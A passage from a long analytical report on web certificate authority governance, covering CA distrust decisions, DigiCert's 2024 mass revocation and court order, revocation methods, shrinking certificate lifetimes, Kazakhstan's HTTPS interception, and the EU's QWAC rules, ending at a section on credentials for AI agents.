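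Defenders also point out that the reasoning is public. Mozilla's treatment of Entrust supports this, since Mozilla published the list of incidents, set a deadline for a reply, invited comments and explained its decision. But Google announced its decision 20 days after Entrust's report, while Mozilla was still reviewing the report, and Google's notice on Chunghwa and Netlock gave far less detail. Microsoft's action against TrustCor was worse because, according to McPherson, it came without warning and applied from a date that had already passed, which hurt more than 1,200 customers who had bought certificates that November.

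A third defence is that several root programs decide separately. This protects well against one program favouring a CA without good reason, because a CA needs every major browser to accept it. But it does little to prevent an unjustified exclusion, because the strictest large browser decides for everyone, as Apple did with certificate lifetimes.

Separate decisions by browser makers help address Google's conflict of interest. Mozilla sells no certificates and also excluded TrustCor and Entrust, so those exclusions were unlikely to have been made to help Google's own CA. Google's notice about Chunghwa and Netlock does not give the same reassurance. Google had also exempted a CA that it ran from its plan for Symantec, and it would be wise to explain its decisions most fully where people are most likely to suspect its motives.

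On balance, the objection is a valid criticism of the procedure in some of these cases, but not of the power to exclude. With little extra work, root programs could name the incidents they rely on, give the CA a fixed time to answer, and publish their response to its answer. An outside review is harder to arrange, but it need not put users at risk. Browsers could still drop a hacked CA the same day. When a CA is accused of years of poor conduct and the cut-off is months away, a reviewer could hear the case before that date.

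Hurst has less sympathy for the CAs. In Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), he argues that a "pattern" usually means that a CA has misidentified the causes of its failures, repeated those failures and broken its promises. He also rejects the excuse that a breach has nothing to do with security, because CAs accepted the rules when they joined. This is a good reason to punish repeated breaches, but a root program must still specify which breaches make up the pattern.

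### Penalties short of removal

*Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?*, an essay by a former engineer at a CA, argues that trust is too all-or-nothing. A CA that misses a revocation deadline has to file another incident report, and usually nothing else happens. The author, apparently writing before Entrust's removal, thought a CA would probably keep its place unless it was actively malicious. That proved too pessimistic when Entrust was removed soon afterwards, but Entrust's record also shows how long a CA could keep missing deadlines.

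The essay's most promising proposal is to shorten the certificate lifetimes allowed to a CA that fails to revoke on time, first to 180 days and eventually to ten. This penalty addresses the failure directly, because a certificate that expires in ten days hardly needs revocation, and browsers can check lifetimes automatically. It would have suited Entrust. Customers without automation would probably leave, so for some CAs the penalty would amount to slow removal. It will also have less effect as the general limit falls to 47 days.

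A ban on issuing EV certificates would have addressed the errors that started Entrust's final crisis, but not its late revocation of other types. The author also suggests barring a badly run CA from major domain endings such as .com, or limiting a national CA to its own country's domains, as Microsoft already does with government CAs. Limiting Chunghwa or Netlock to domestic domains would have protected most of the world and let local websites keep their supplier. But Taiwanese and Hungarian users would still have been at risk, and Mozilla had rejected WoSign's offer to issue only in China because it would have left local users exposed in the same way.

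Root programs already allow one middle course, in which a CA loses the power to issue certificates but keeps its customers, as Google had planned for Symantec. Mozilla supported an arrangement of this kind between Entrust and SSL.com. It was also willing to let TrustCor continue under another CA, as long as the other CA did all domain and email checks and all issuance on its own systems.

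## DigiCert, 2024: a mass revocation meets a court order

In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust as a certificate issuer, partly because Entrust had been slow to revoke certificates. A month later DigiCert, the second-largest issuer of web certificates by volume, had to revoke 83,267 of them within 24 hours. One customer went to court to stop the revocation and won a delay of a few days.

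### A missing underscore

DigiCert had several ways to check that an applicant controlled a domain, including one that used the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of names. DigiCert gave the applicant a random value, and the applicant created a DNS entry that pointed from a new subdomain to DigiCert. For foo.example.com, the new subdomain was _[random value].foo.example.com. Only someone who manages the domain's DNS entries should be able to add one.

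For years, one part of DigiCert's software left out the underscore. DigiCert (2024) told customers that the underscore kept the random value from matching a real subdomain by chance, and that the odds of this were "practically negligible". A participant in the public incident thread correctly replied that the real danger was deliberate abuse, which DigiCert's explanation had understated. Some services, such as No-IP, let any customer create subdomains under a shared domain and point them anywhere. These services can protect themselves by blocking names that begin with an underscore, but without the underscore, a stranger could have registered DigiCert's random value as an ordinary subdomain and obtained a certificate for the service's own domain.

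The fault dated from August 2019, when DigiCert began splitting its old software into separate services and left out one step. An unrelated redesign fixed it by accident in June 2024. Around then, an outsider emailed DigiCert about its random values. DigiCert investigated and found nothing. It investigated again only after the outsider persisted and other members of the CA/Browser Forum advised it to. In *DigiCert*, the company's main incident report, Rowley admitted that staff had not taken seriously problem reports that lacked certificate serial numbers.

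The 83,267 certificates belonged to 6,807 subscribers. Fewer were probably faulty, but DigiCert's system had not recorded which checks included an underscore, so the company had to treat all the certificates as suspect.

### From 24 hours to five days

The Baseline Requirements require a CA to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of getting evidence that the certificate's domain check is unreliable. *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), a second report about the delay, gives the sequence of events in universal time.

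| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the flaw publicly and says it expects no delay |
| 29 July, 22:36 | It finishes its list of certificates and notifies customers |
| 30 July, 11:33 | It learns that a customer has asked a court to block revocation |
| 30 July, about 19:00 | The court grants the order |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert postpones revocation for all customers, to 3 August at the latest |
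| 3 August, 20:47 | It reports that it has revoked all 83,267 certificates |

DigiCert counted the 24 hours from when it had the list of affected certificates. Others in the thread argued that the clock starts when a CA learns of the problem, and by their count DigiCert had used most of the time before it told anyone which certificates were affected. Only one team had access to the data, and that team was not readily available.

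Many customers missed the notice or mistook the email for phishing. Most had no software to replace certificates automatically. heise online's *DigiCert* reported that a large German telecoms company ordered extra shifts on the Saturday to replace several thousand certificates.

DigiCert had planned to refuse every request for more time, so it had not recorded which customers had a good reason. Once it allowed one delay, many others asked for one, saying their circumstances were exceptional too. By 1 August staff could no longer keep up with the claims, and DigiCert extended the deadline to 3 August for everyone who had not finished. Rowley's colleague Tim Hollebeek later wrote that most customers had simply said there was "not enough time".

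### What the order decided

The customer was Alegeus Technologies, whose payment platform American health insurers and administrators use to run employee benefits. In its court filing, quoted in the blog post *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), Alegeus said it needed the cooperation of hundreds of clients to replace its certificates, and that its contracts generally entitled those clients to much more than 24 hours' notice.

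Alegeus asked for a temporary restraining order, which forbids an act until a court can consider the dispute properly. Courts can grant one without hearing the other side. The applicant has to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that it is likely to win its case, that it has more to lose than its opponent, and that the order is in the public interest.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders*, a presentation to the Forum in March 2025, summarises how Alegeus met these tests. Alegeus argued that millions of people could lose access to healthcare accounts and that it would itself face penalties and lawsuits. It said a seven-day delay would not harm DigiCert, which had caused the problem. It also said that DigiCert had promised it valid certificates and had broken the contract by checking them improperly.

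The contract argument was the weakest. The Baseline Requirements make subscribers acknowledge that a CA may revoke a certificate immediately when the rules require it, and DigiCert's standard subscriber agreement allowed revocation without notice. But the court had not received all the contract documents. The main agreement between the two companies was, by its own terms, their entire agreement, and according to the blog post, it contained no relevant mention of revocation.

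The order temporarily stopped DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. It did not bind the browser makers, who could still have blocked the certificates in their own software. It also applied only to Alegeus, and DigiCert itself decided to give its other 6,806 affected customers an extension. DigiCert had been discussing hospitals, telecoms networks and other critical services with root programs before the order, so the lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the delay. The two companies resolved their dispute within days, and no court ruled on whether DigiCert had the right to revoke the certificates or whether 24 hours was a reasonable deadline.

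One participant in the thread pointed out that nobody could have sued in time if DigiCert had revoked the certificates first and notified customers afterwards. But many sites would then have gone down without warning. Advance notice gives customers time to replace their certificates, but also time to go to court.

### Let's Encrypt's million exceptions

Four years before DigiCert's mass revocation, Let's Encrypt, another large CA, also missed a revocation deadline to avoid breaking websites. On 29 February 2020 it found a bug in how it checked CAA records, DNS entries in which a domain's owner lists the CAs allowed to issue certificates for it. When a request contained several domains that needed rechecking, the software checked one of them repeatedly instead of checking each one. According to Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020), the CA stopped issuing certificates two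 minutes after confirming the bug and had a fix running about two hours later. The bug might have affected about three million certificates, 2.6% of the CA's active total.

Josh Aas of Let's Encrypt asked Mozilla for an exemption. Mozilla replied that it did not grant exceptions, but that a CA had to decide for itself whether revoking on time would do more harm than good. By the deadline on 5 March, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 of the affected certificates, or 56%. It left 1,336,893 in place, most of them still in use.

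Its main argument was that a mass revocation for a minor fault could leave some users exposed to serious ones later, because they would turn off revocation checks and few would turn them back on. People who met a revocation error would search for a way around it, and the top Google result for the Firefox error gave instructions for turning off the checks.

Let's Encrypt could also separate the riskiest certificates from the rest. It found 445 for domains whose records did not allow it to issue certificates, and revoked those on time. All its certificates lasted 90 days at most, and the last of the remainder had expired or been revoked by 29 May. DigiCert could not tell good checks from bad ones, and its certificates could last up to 398 days, but it finished in five days, while Let's Encrypt took three months.

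### Strict deadlines or exceptions

One argument for a strict deadline is that a site has to replace its certificate within hours if someone publishes its private key, regardless of its contracts. As with Entrust, delays in revoking harmless certificates suggest that revoking dangerous ones would be delayed too. Exceptions also reward customers who never automated certificate replacement, and in July 2024 one exception quickly led to many more requests.

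Hospitals and payment companies can answer that stopping their services is sure to cause harm, even though the faulty check may have caused none. Alex, a reader of the blog post, argued that by suing to keep its certificates, Alegeus had shown that it did authorise them, so it was hard to see what anyone gained by revoking them. The deadline exists for certificates that might belong to an impostor, which Alegeus plainly was not.

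This argument works for Alegeus but not for 6,807 subscribers whom nobody had rechecked. A better exception would have required a customer to pass a correct domain check during the 24 hours and confirm its existing certificates. DigiCert could then have left those certificates in place for a few more days at little risk. Adding a DNS entry is usually much quicker than installing new certificates on every server. Ryan Dickson of the Chrome root program suggested in the thread that a CA could run several kinds of check before issuing a certificate, and keep the certificate if only one kind later proved faulty. Neither idea would help with a stolen key, because its certificate must be revoked however critical the service is.

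The rules should define such an exception in advance. Members can change the deadlines by vote, as they did with the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC006* (2018), a "Revocation Timeline Extension" that passed without a vote against. In 2024, as in 2020, the browser makers refused to grant exceptions and left the decision to the CA. Google told DigiCert that it was best placed to weigh the risks, and that a single late revocation would not lead to punishment. This policy makes a CA think carefully, because it may have to defend its choice later, but it leaves the decision to a company whose customers are all asking for more time.

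### What root programs now require

Mozilla's response began with *Proposal for an Interim Policy to Address Delayed Revocation* (Wilson, 2024), which included the idea that a CA should revoke by default and delay only when a subscriber explicitly asked and gave the necessary information. By December, *MRSP 3.0* (Wilson, 2024) had dropped plans to track individual domains and collect signed statements from subscribers, and emphasized preparation.

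In the resulting policy, Mozilla repeats that it grants no exceptions to revocation deadlines. Since 1 September 2025, it has required CAs to warn subscribers not to use public web certificates on systems that cannot tolerate timely revocation. Customer agreements must require subscribers to cooperate with the deadlines and acknowledge the CA's duty to follow the rules. A CA that delays anyway must explain in detail what extensive harm third parties would have suffered and why the case was rare and unavoidable. The delay must also appear in the CA's next audit statement, and repeated delays without good reason can lead to removal.

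These clauses would have weakened Alegeus's claim that it was likely to win, but they cannot prevent a judge from granting a short-term order, especially when the applicant describes patients who cannot access their money. The presentation to the Forum therefore suggested requiring CAs to contest such orders. It also suggested that the industry prepare a standard response and help outside parties put their views to the court.

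The CA/Browser Forum also made mass revocation plans compulsory for every CA. Its *Ballot SC-089* (2025) passed with 29 CAs in favour, none against, and Entrust abstaining. Under the rule, *Mass Revocation Plans*, each plan must set out what triggers it, how the CA will reach customers, who does what, and how long each step should take. CAs must test their plans every year, but without revoking any certificates in use. An earlier Mozilla draft would have required them to revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days. That would have been a better test, because a simulation cannot show whether real customers will read the email and act on it, which is where DigiCert's revocation went wrong.

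### Why revocation often fails

Even when a CA revokes on time, the certificate keeps working in any software that has not received notice of the revocation. The oldest way to distribute this notice is the certificate revocation list, a signed file in which a CA publishes the serial numbers of revoked certificates. Mozilla's *CRLite* counts about 3,000 active lists with a combined size of 300 MB. To keep complete copies, a browser would have to download the lists repeatedly, and no browser does this.

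Browsers could instead query the CA's status service live, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). DigiNotar's incomplete records had already exposed one weakness of this method. The queries also delayed new connections by a median of 100 milliseconds. They revealed which site someone at a given network address was visiting, both to the CA and, because they were usually unencrypted, to anyone watching the network.

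The worst problem came when a browser got no answer to its status query. If browsers had refused to load the page, every site would have depended on its CA's status service, so they usually loaded it anyway. This weakened the check when it was needed most, because a thief who can intercept a victim's traffic can usually block the status query too.

Live queries are now disappearing. Let's Encrypt handled about 340 billion a month at the peak in early 2025, then switched the service off on 6 August, mainly for privacy (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). Google's own CA planned to follow, but postponed its shutdown to 1 May 2026 because some users needed longer (Google Trust Services, 2025, *October 2025*).

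Chrome instead sends its users a short list of selected revocations. When Mozilla compared the two browsers' methods, Chrome's list held about 35,000 of the web's four million revocations. DigiCert revoked more than twice that many certificates in five days, so many Chrome users would probably never have seen a warning for most of them.

Firefox now has a method, CRLite, that covers every revoked certificate in the public logs. CRLite compresses these certificates into a filter, a compact data structure used to test whether a given certificate is in the set. A simple filter sometimes identifies a valid certificate as revoked. Because the logs list which certificates exist, Mozilla can find these errors in advance and add a second filter to correct them. Firefox downloads about 300 kB a day on average and updates its copy every 12 hours. It does each check on the user's own computer, so nobody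 else learns which site the check was for.

Mozilla switched this on for all desktop users from Firefox 137, in 2025. It greatly improves revocation for them, but not for other software. The hinge supplier's order system would benefit only if somebody built a similar check into it.

### From revocation to expiry

Nearly all software checks a certificate's expiry date, and does so without contacting anyone. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) therefore repeated the argument made for SC22 in 2019, and called lifetimes "incredibly reliable". It added that CAs do not always revoke certificates even when the rules require it.

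The maximum lifetime of a web certificate fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. By then a CA will be able to reuse a domain check for only ten days, so nearly every renewal will need a new check.

Some certificates already have much shorter lifetimes. Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* announces certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week, for any subscriber who selects them. Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* notes that Google Trust Services also issues short-lived certificates. The Baseline Requirements exempt certificates this short-lived from the duty to revoke. The exemption originally covered certificates lasting up to ten days, and later those lasting up to seven. If all 83,267 of DigiCert's certificates had been this short-lived,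 DigiCert would not have had to revoke them within 24 hours, and Alegeus would have had no revocation to block.

### How long a bad certificate stays usable

A simple formula gives the time for which a thief can use a stolen certificate and its key:

**exposure = D + C + min(L, R)**

D is the time until someone detects the theft, and C is the time the CA then takes to decide to revoke. L is the lifetime the certificate has left when the CA decides, and R is the time the revocation takes to reach the relying party. If the certificate expires before the CA decides, exposure ends at expiry, so total exposure can never exceed the lifetime that remained at the time of the theft.

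Suppose a thief steals the key on the day the certificate is issued, the owner notices three days later, and the CA decides to revoke the certificate a day after that. Firefox receives the revocation within 12 hours, but a program that doesn't check for revocations never receives it.

| Certificate lifetime | Exposure in Firefox | Exposure in a program that never checks |
|---|---|---|
| 47 days | 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 days | 3 + 1 + 43 = 47 days |
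| 6 days | 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 days | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 days |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |

Working revocation cuts the exposure after a theft by 90% for a 47-day certificate and by a day and a half for a six-day certificate. It makes no difference for a one-hour certificate, which expires long before anyone notices the theft.

Short lifetimes are even more valuable when detection is slow. If the owner takes 30 days to notice, a 47-day certificate stays dangerous for 31.5 days even in Firefox, compared with six days in every browser for a six-day certificate. The Fina certificates for 1.1.1.1 went unnoticed for more than 18 months, so assuming detection within three days may be optimistic.

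The formula holds only if the thief cannot renew the certificate. If a website keeps the same key when it renews, a thief who has copied the key can also use the new certificate, because certificates are public. A flawed domain check causes the same problem. DigiCert's check was faulty for almost five years, and an impostor who could pass it once could probably have passed it at every renewal. Short lifetimes therefore help only if each renewal uses a new key and a sound check.

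### Who controls renewal

A CA can refuse each time a website renews its certificate. A website with a 398-day certificate renews about once a year. With 47-day certificates it will renew about eight times a year, with six-day certificates about 60 times, and with one-hour certificates 8,760 times.

Refusing to renew a certificate attracts less scrutiny than revoking one. A CA has to justify a revocation under published rules, and a court can forbid it for a week. To keep a site running on six-day certificates, a court would have to order the CA to keep issuing new ones, and judges are generally more reluctant to compel an act than to forbid one. The CA might also argue that the order would make it violate the Baseline Requirements every few days.

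After July 2024, the debate was already turning to renewal. A representative of Sectigo, a competitor, suggested that DigiCert should refuse all future certificates to customers who sued to prevent revocation. Hollebeek doubted that a CA could restrict anyone's right to go to court, but he supported limiting certificate lifetimes for domains whose owners had missed a revocation deadline. He also objected to letting CAs revoke without a reason, because some had used the threat of revocation to stop customers from leaving. A CA could use renewal for the same purpose, and might never have to give a reason.

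On the web, competition limits this power. A site that one CA refuses can go to another, provided its software can switch before the old certificate expires. A 47-day certificate usually leaves enough time for this, but a six-day one may not. Whoever manages a domain's DNS entries also gains power, because renewals will require new domain checks whichever CA the site uses.

An outage can do as much damage as a refusal. If a CA cannot issue for a week, sites with 47-day certificates will mostly be fine if they renew early, but every site that relies on its six-day certificates will go offline unless it has a second supplier. CAs also need a way to tell subscribers' software to replace a certificate early. After 2020, Let's Encrypt set out to design a protocol for this. Four years later, adopting that protocol was the only action DigiCert promised in its report on the delay. DigiCert first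 gave a placeholder date in January 2038, then corrected it to December 2024.

One-hour credentials would suit the hinge supplier. It could ignore revocation lists and check only the expiry time, and a thief who copied the agent's credential would have at most an hour to use it. But the company that renews the credential could then halt the furniture maker's orders within an hour by not renewing it. It might do this because the agent was malfunctioning or a bill was unpaid, or the renewal might fail because the company's own servers were down. The supplier would see the same expired credential in all three cases.

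## Kazakhstan and the European Union: governments that claim the right to name issuers

In 2011 the Dutch government had to ask Microsoft for a week's delay before Windows rejected DigiNotar. Kazakhstan and the European Union have since gone further and claimed the right to decide which issuers people's browsers accept. Kazakhstan used this power in 2019 to intercept private traffic. The EU adopted its law in 2024 to let visitors see which company runs a website, and the law put the issuers under public supervision.

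### Kazakhstan's "security certificate"

In November 2015, Kazakhstan's government changed its communications law to make internet providers use a "national security certificate" for traffic to and from other countries, according to *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020). The government also took the ordinary route of asking Mozilla to add its root certificate to Firefox. Mozilla refused because the audit reports were incomplete and the root seemed likely to be used to intercept traffic. Several organisations sued over the law, and the government dropped this first plan.

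On 17 July 2019 the government tried again, this time without asking a browser maker. Internet providers told their customers to install the government's root certificate on every phone and computer. The mobile company Tele2 texted customers, citing the communications law and warning of problems with some websites for anyone who did not comply. The certificate's official purpose was to protect people from fraud, hacking and illegal content.

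When someone opened Facebook, the browser's first message included the site's name in unencrypted form. Equipment in the network of Kazakhtelecom, the state-owned provider, checked for certain names. When it found one, it connected to the real server and fetched the genuine certificate. It then made a copy with the same names but a different key, signed the copy under the government's root, and sent it to the browser. The browser now had an encrypted connection to Kazakhtelecom's equipment, which could read everything before passing it on to Facebook over a second connection.

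A browser without the government's root rejected the substitute certificate, while one with it showed the usual lock icon. Neither public certificate logs nor pinning, which had exposed DigiNotar's false google.com certificate, would have prevented this, because the users had installed the root themselves. They could refuse to install it, but most of the affected sites had instructed browsers never to accept a doubtful connection, so users without the root could not click past the warning to reach those sites.

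### What researchers measured

Sundara Raman and colleagues began with 52 measurement devices inside Kazakhstan, only two of which received false certificates. They then found that the interception equipment reacted to traffic entering the country as well as traffic leaving it. This meant they could connect from North America to a server in Kazakhstan, request facebook.com, and see whether a false certificate came back. They could therefore run much larger tests without involving people in Kazakhstan, who might have faced legal trouble.

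Researchers tested connections to 6,736 servers. They received false certificates for 459 of them (7%) when connecting from North America, and for 1,598 (24%) when connecting from a rented server inside Kazakhstan. Every affected connection passed through Kazakhtelecom. These percentages count routes to servers, not people. Nobody outside the government seems to know how many users installed the root certificate or had their messages read, and the companies the researchers contacted shared no figures.

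The researchers also tested the 10,000 most popular domains and found 37 that triggered interception. Google ran 20 of them, Facebook seven and the Russian company Mail.Ru seven, and the other three included Twitter. Most were social media and messaging services, which fits surveillance far better than protection against fraud. The system also weakened security, because until 19 July its false certificates used 1,024-bit keys, which other governments could probably break.

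Interception ran on and off for 21 days and stopped on 7 August. EFF reported that the authorities called it a successful pilot and said they might use it again.

### Why browser makers overrode their users

Browsers normally accept any root that someone installs on their own computer. Google's *Protecting Chrome users in Kazakhstan* (2019) explains that developers use this feature to test websites and companies use it to inspect traffic on their own networks. On 21 August 2019 Google and Mozilla made an exception and blocked the Kazakh root even for users who had installed it.

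Mozilla argued that these users were trusting a CA that followed no rules and could issue a certificate for any website to anyone. The objection that blocking the root overrode users' choices is weak, because the providers had misled people about the root's purpose and those who refused it would lose access to the sites. If interception resumed under the same root, however, the block would keep Firefox and Chrome users' messages private but prevent them from opening the intercepted sites at all.

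The block also came two weeks after the interception had ended. Kazakhstan created another root in 2020, and Mozilla (2020) announced that it would block that one together with Apple, Google and Microsoft. *Kazakhstan*, a later report by OONI, a group that measures internet censorship, also covers interception attacks and the blocking of news and human rights sites. Browser makers can make a hostile root useless, but they cannot stop a state that controls the network from trying again.

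### What Article 45 requires

A qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC) links a website to the person or company that runs it. "Qualified" means a public authority has approved the issuer. The EU set up the legal framework in 2014 in eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identification and related services, but did not then require browsers to recognise QWACs.

Under Article 45 of the European Union's revised law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024), QWACs "shall be recognised by providers of web-browsers", who must also display the certified identity in a user-friendly way. Nobody may add mandatory requirements for QWACs beyond the EU's own. Small browser makers are exempt from supporting QWACs during their first five years, and websites do not have to use them.

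Each member state designates a supervisory body, or agrees to use another member state's. The supervisor grants issuers qualified status and examines their audit reports. It can also audit an issuer itself, order it to correct faults, or withdraw its status. National trusted lists show which issuers are qualified, and browsers must recognise an issuer from any of these lists, so a Greek supervisor's approval also counts in Finland. The supervisors report every year to the European Commission, which makes the reports available to the European Parliament and the member governments.

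### What happens when a browser maker objects

Article 45a forbids browser makers to take measures against QWACs, with one exception:

1. The browser maker must have "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or a loss of integrity that affects an identified certificate or set of certificates.
2. It may then take precautionary measures against those certificates without asking permission.
3. It must promptly notify the Commission, the supervisory body, the issuer and the certificate's holder in writing, giving its concerns and describing the measures.
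4. The supervisor acknowledges the notice and investigates.
5. If the supervisor does not withdraw the qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

The browser maker can thus act first, but the supervisor makes the final decision. The article sets no deadline for the investigation. Under the article, the supervisor's final step is a request rather than an order, but a browser maker that refused would probably breach its general duty to recognise QWACs.

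DigiNotar's forged certificates would easily have met the test. Entrust is a harder case, because Google and Mozilla removed it mainly for late revocations and broken promises. TrustCor is harder still, because neither browser maker had found a single misissued certificate. Google accused Chunghwa Telecom of a loss of integrity, but it meant the company's conduct, while Article 45a refers to the integrity of certificates. The exception therefore fits a break-in much better than a long record of poor conduct, which has become the more common reason for removing a CA.

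### One certificate or two

These limits would be alarming if every EU-approved issuer could also vouch for the encrypted connection, because a compromised issuer could then do what Kazakhstan did without anyone having to install a root. Recital 65 of the regulation says that the duty to recognise QWACs leaves browser makers free to ensure web security, check domains and encrypt traffic with whatever technology they consider most appropriate. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not impose duties, so the technical design matters too.

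Ristić (2025), in *QWAC Technical Details Emerge*, describes the two designs in the standard for browsers. In the first, a single certificate secures the connection and names the company. This certificate must meet the Baseline Requirements and the root programs' rules like any other web certificate, so its issuer must be a CA that browsers already accept.

In the second design, an ordinary certificate from a CA in the browser's root store secures the connection, and a separate QWAC names the company. The website publishes a file, signed with the QWAC's private key, listing the ordinary certificates that the QWAC accompanies. The browser checks the connection as usual, then fetches the file and checks the QWAC against the EU's trusted lists. If everything matches, it displays the company's name.

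With two certificates, a dishonest QWAC issuer cannot decrypt anyone's traffic. It can still put a false name on a website, for example by certifying that a bank runs a fraudster's domain. That is a serious failure for a certificate meant to identify companies, but much less dangerous than the power Kazakhstan's root gave its government.

This design makes more work for website operators, who need two certificates and must keep the file up to date as certificates change. Those changes will become more frequent as certificate lifetimes fall to 47 days. Ristić found no explanation in the standard for having two designs. He suspected that many EU-approved issuers did not want to become public CAs, and that the root programs wanted this even less.

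Browsers and the EU can disagree about whether to trust an issuer, as they did with Austria's GLOBALTRUST. Chrome decided to stop accepting its new certificates. In the discussion *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for GLOBALTRUST 2020 in the Chrome Root Store*, GLOBALTRUST's owner said it had stopped issuing website certificates under the Forum's rules until it fixed its problems, but would continue to issue QWACs because it was still qualified under EU law. With separate certificates for the connection and the name, Chrome can refuse to let GLOBALTRUST secure connections and still display the names it certifies.

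### The state of the rules and the browsers

The regulation required the Commission to name the technical standards by 21 May 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* followed almost seven months late, on 16 December 2025. It applies from 6 January 2027, which gives auditors time to check the issuers. For browsers, it names the ETSI standard that contains the two designs. It also repeats that browser makers remain free to secure the web as they see fit.

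Firefox has verified and displayed QWACs since version 153, released on 21 July 2026, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026). The change covers desktop computers but not Android, according to Mozilla's *enable QWACs by default on desktop*. Google has also prepared Chrome for QWACs. Chromium's *Populate EUTL in TrustStoreChrome* describes adding the EU's trusted lists as a separate store for QWAC issuers, to comply with the revised regulation. Chromium's *VerifyQWACs* puts the new display behind a feature flag, a switch that developers use to hold back unfinished features. The position of Apple's Safari and Microsoft's Edge is less clear.

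The Commission's rules also name standards for QWACs that software uses outside a browser, for instance in payment services. The furniture maker's agent could present one to show the hinge supplier which registered company had sent the order. But Article 45 binds only browser makers, so the supplier would have no duty to accept the certificate. The supplier would still have to find out what the agent was allowed to buy.

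### Public supervision or browser makers' discretion

The EU's best argument is accountability. Four root programs, all run from the United States, decide which CAs Europeans' browsers accept, and a CA they exclude cannot appeal to an outside body. A national supervisor has legal duties, and people can challenge its decisions in court, as DigiNotar's customers did when the Dutch telecoms regulator ended the company's registration. The revised regulation also imposes security and liability obligations on issuers. Supporters add that Europe should not depend on foreign companies for something so basic, and the Dutch government's weekend of pleading with Microsoft is good evidence for that.

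Some of the most vocal support came from companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. The European Signature Dialog, which represents European trust service providers, backed the final compromise (ESD, 2023). It pointed out that Mozilla was the only browser maker to sign the industry's protest and that Firefox had 3% of the world market, but neither point answers the protest's arguments.

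OpenSSF (2023), an open-source security group, joined that protest. It objected that the draft could force browsers to recognise CAs that root programs had rejected, or had removed for repeated failures, and that browser makers could not set further conditions. The Internet Society's *eIDAS Article 45 Recommendations* (2023), written with three digital-rights groups, called the draft ambiguous and noted that browsers' requirements for issuers were in some respects stricter than the EU's. Security researchers also published open letters. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues, 2025) examines these letters and the other side's case. Educated Guesswork's *Can we agree on the facts about QWACs?* complained that much of the debate over the draft took place in private or by press release.

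The final regulation and the Commission's rules answered some of the objections better than others.

| Objection | What the final rules provide | How far this answers it |
|---|---|---|
| A state-approved issuer could enable interception | Browser makers keep control of domain checks and encryption | Mostly, provided courts follow the recital |
| Browsers must accept CAs they have rejected | They must display the identities these CAs certify, but need not let them secure connections | Partly |
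| Browser makers cannot set further conditions | The ban remains for QWACs | Only for the security of connections |
| Excluding a bad issuer will take longer | A browser maker may act before the supervisor decides | Well for break-ins, poorly for repeated rule-breaking |
| One supervisor's mistake exposes users in every member state | Approval in one country still counts in all of them | Hardly, although the likely harm is now a false name |

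Past cases give some support to the worry about supervisors. Browser makers began removing DigiNotar at the end of August 2011, but the Dutch regulator did not end its registration until 14 September. In 2025, an outside researcher rather than the Croatian supervisor exposed Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1. Browser makers were faster than the supervisors in both cases, although Mozilla had briefly exempted the Dutch state's certificates at the government's request, and Microsoft had been accepting Fina's certificates for years.

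This record favours the browser makers on connection security, where a few days' delay can expose hundreds of thousands of people. The EU has a stronger claim over company names. States register companies and their courts settle disputes about them, while a browser maker has no special knowledge of who owns a furniture business. The two-certificate design roughly follows this division. The single-certificate design could still cause trouble if a root program refused an EU-approved issuer and the issuer argued in court that Article 45 entitled its certificates to full recognition.

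### Russia and the limits of private neutrality

Private issuers are also subject to their governments' laws. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, sanctions prevented some Russian organisations from buying or renewing certificates abroad, and some foreign CAs stopped serving Russian customers altogether. In March, Russia's digital ministry set up a national CA and offered Russian organisations free certificates. The main Western browsers did not include its root, so visitors to a site that used one of the new certificates needed a Russian browser, such as Yandex's, or had to install the root themselves.

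Whoever controls such a root can issue trusted certificates for any site, unless the browser limits the root to certain domains. The Russian state therefore gained the same technical means of interception that Kazakhstan had used, though this does not prove that Russia used it. Many Russian sites kept their foreign certificates because the sanctions did not cover everyone. But the organisations that lost theirs had not been found to have faulty certificates or unsound domain checks. The foreign CAs were obeying their own countries' laws or making a political choice, and the Baseline Requirements did not prevent this.

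A government CA can also enter a root store by agreement, as the Saudi and Thai ones did with Microsoft, though not with the other root programs. Microsoft restricts such CAs to their own countries' domains, which limits the harm to people elsewhere but does little to protect Saudi or Thai users who distrust their own government.

Srivastava and colleagues note that economists once expected only states, with their power to tax and compel, to supply public goods. The web's trust system developed mostly without states, so a shared system of issuers can be founded without one. But the companies it depends on must obey the law wherever they operate. If the furniture maker and the hinge supplier rely on one issuer in a third country, a sanctions decision there could stop their agents from dealing with each other overnight, even if both companies and their agents had followed every rule.

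## Certificates for AI agents: one shared root or a federation of companies

The furniture maker's agent can still identify itself to the hinge supplier with an ordinary web certificate, but it will lose that option in 2027. Web certificates have usually allowed both a website to identify itself to visitors and a program to identify itself to a website it calls. Browser root programs are now removing the second use, called client authentication, from the certificates they accept, and two companies that have never dealt with each other have no general replacement for it.

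### The last dates for client authentication

Google first planned to end client authentication under Chrome's roots in June 2026, then moved the final deadline to 15 March 2027. Under Google's current policy, only intermediate CAs disclosed before 15 June 2026 may issue certificates for both server and client authentication until the March 2027 deadline. If Google finds a violation, it sets a cut-off date for the CA's root 90 days later.

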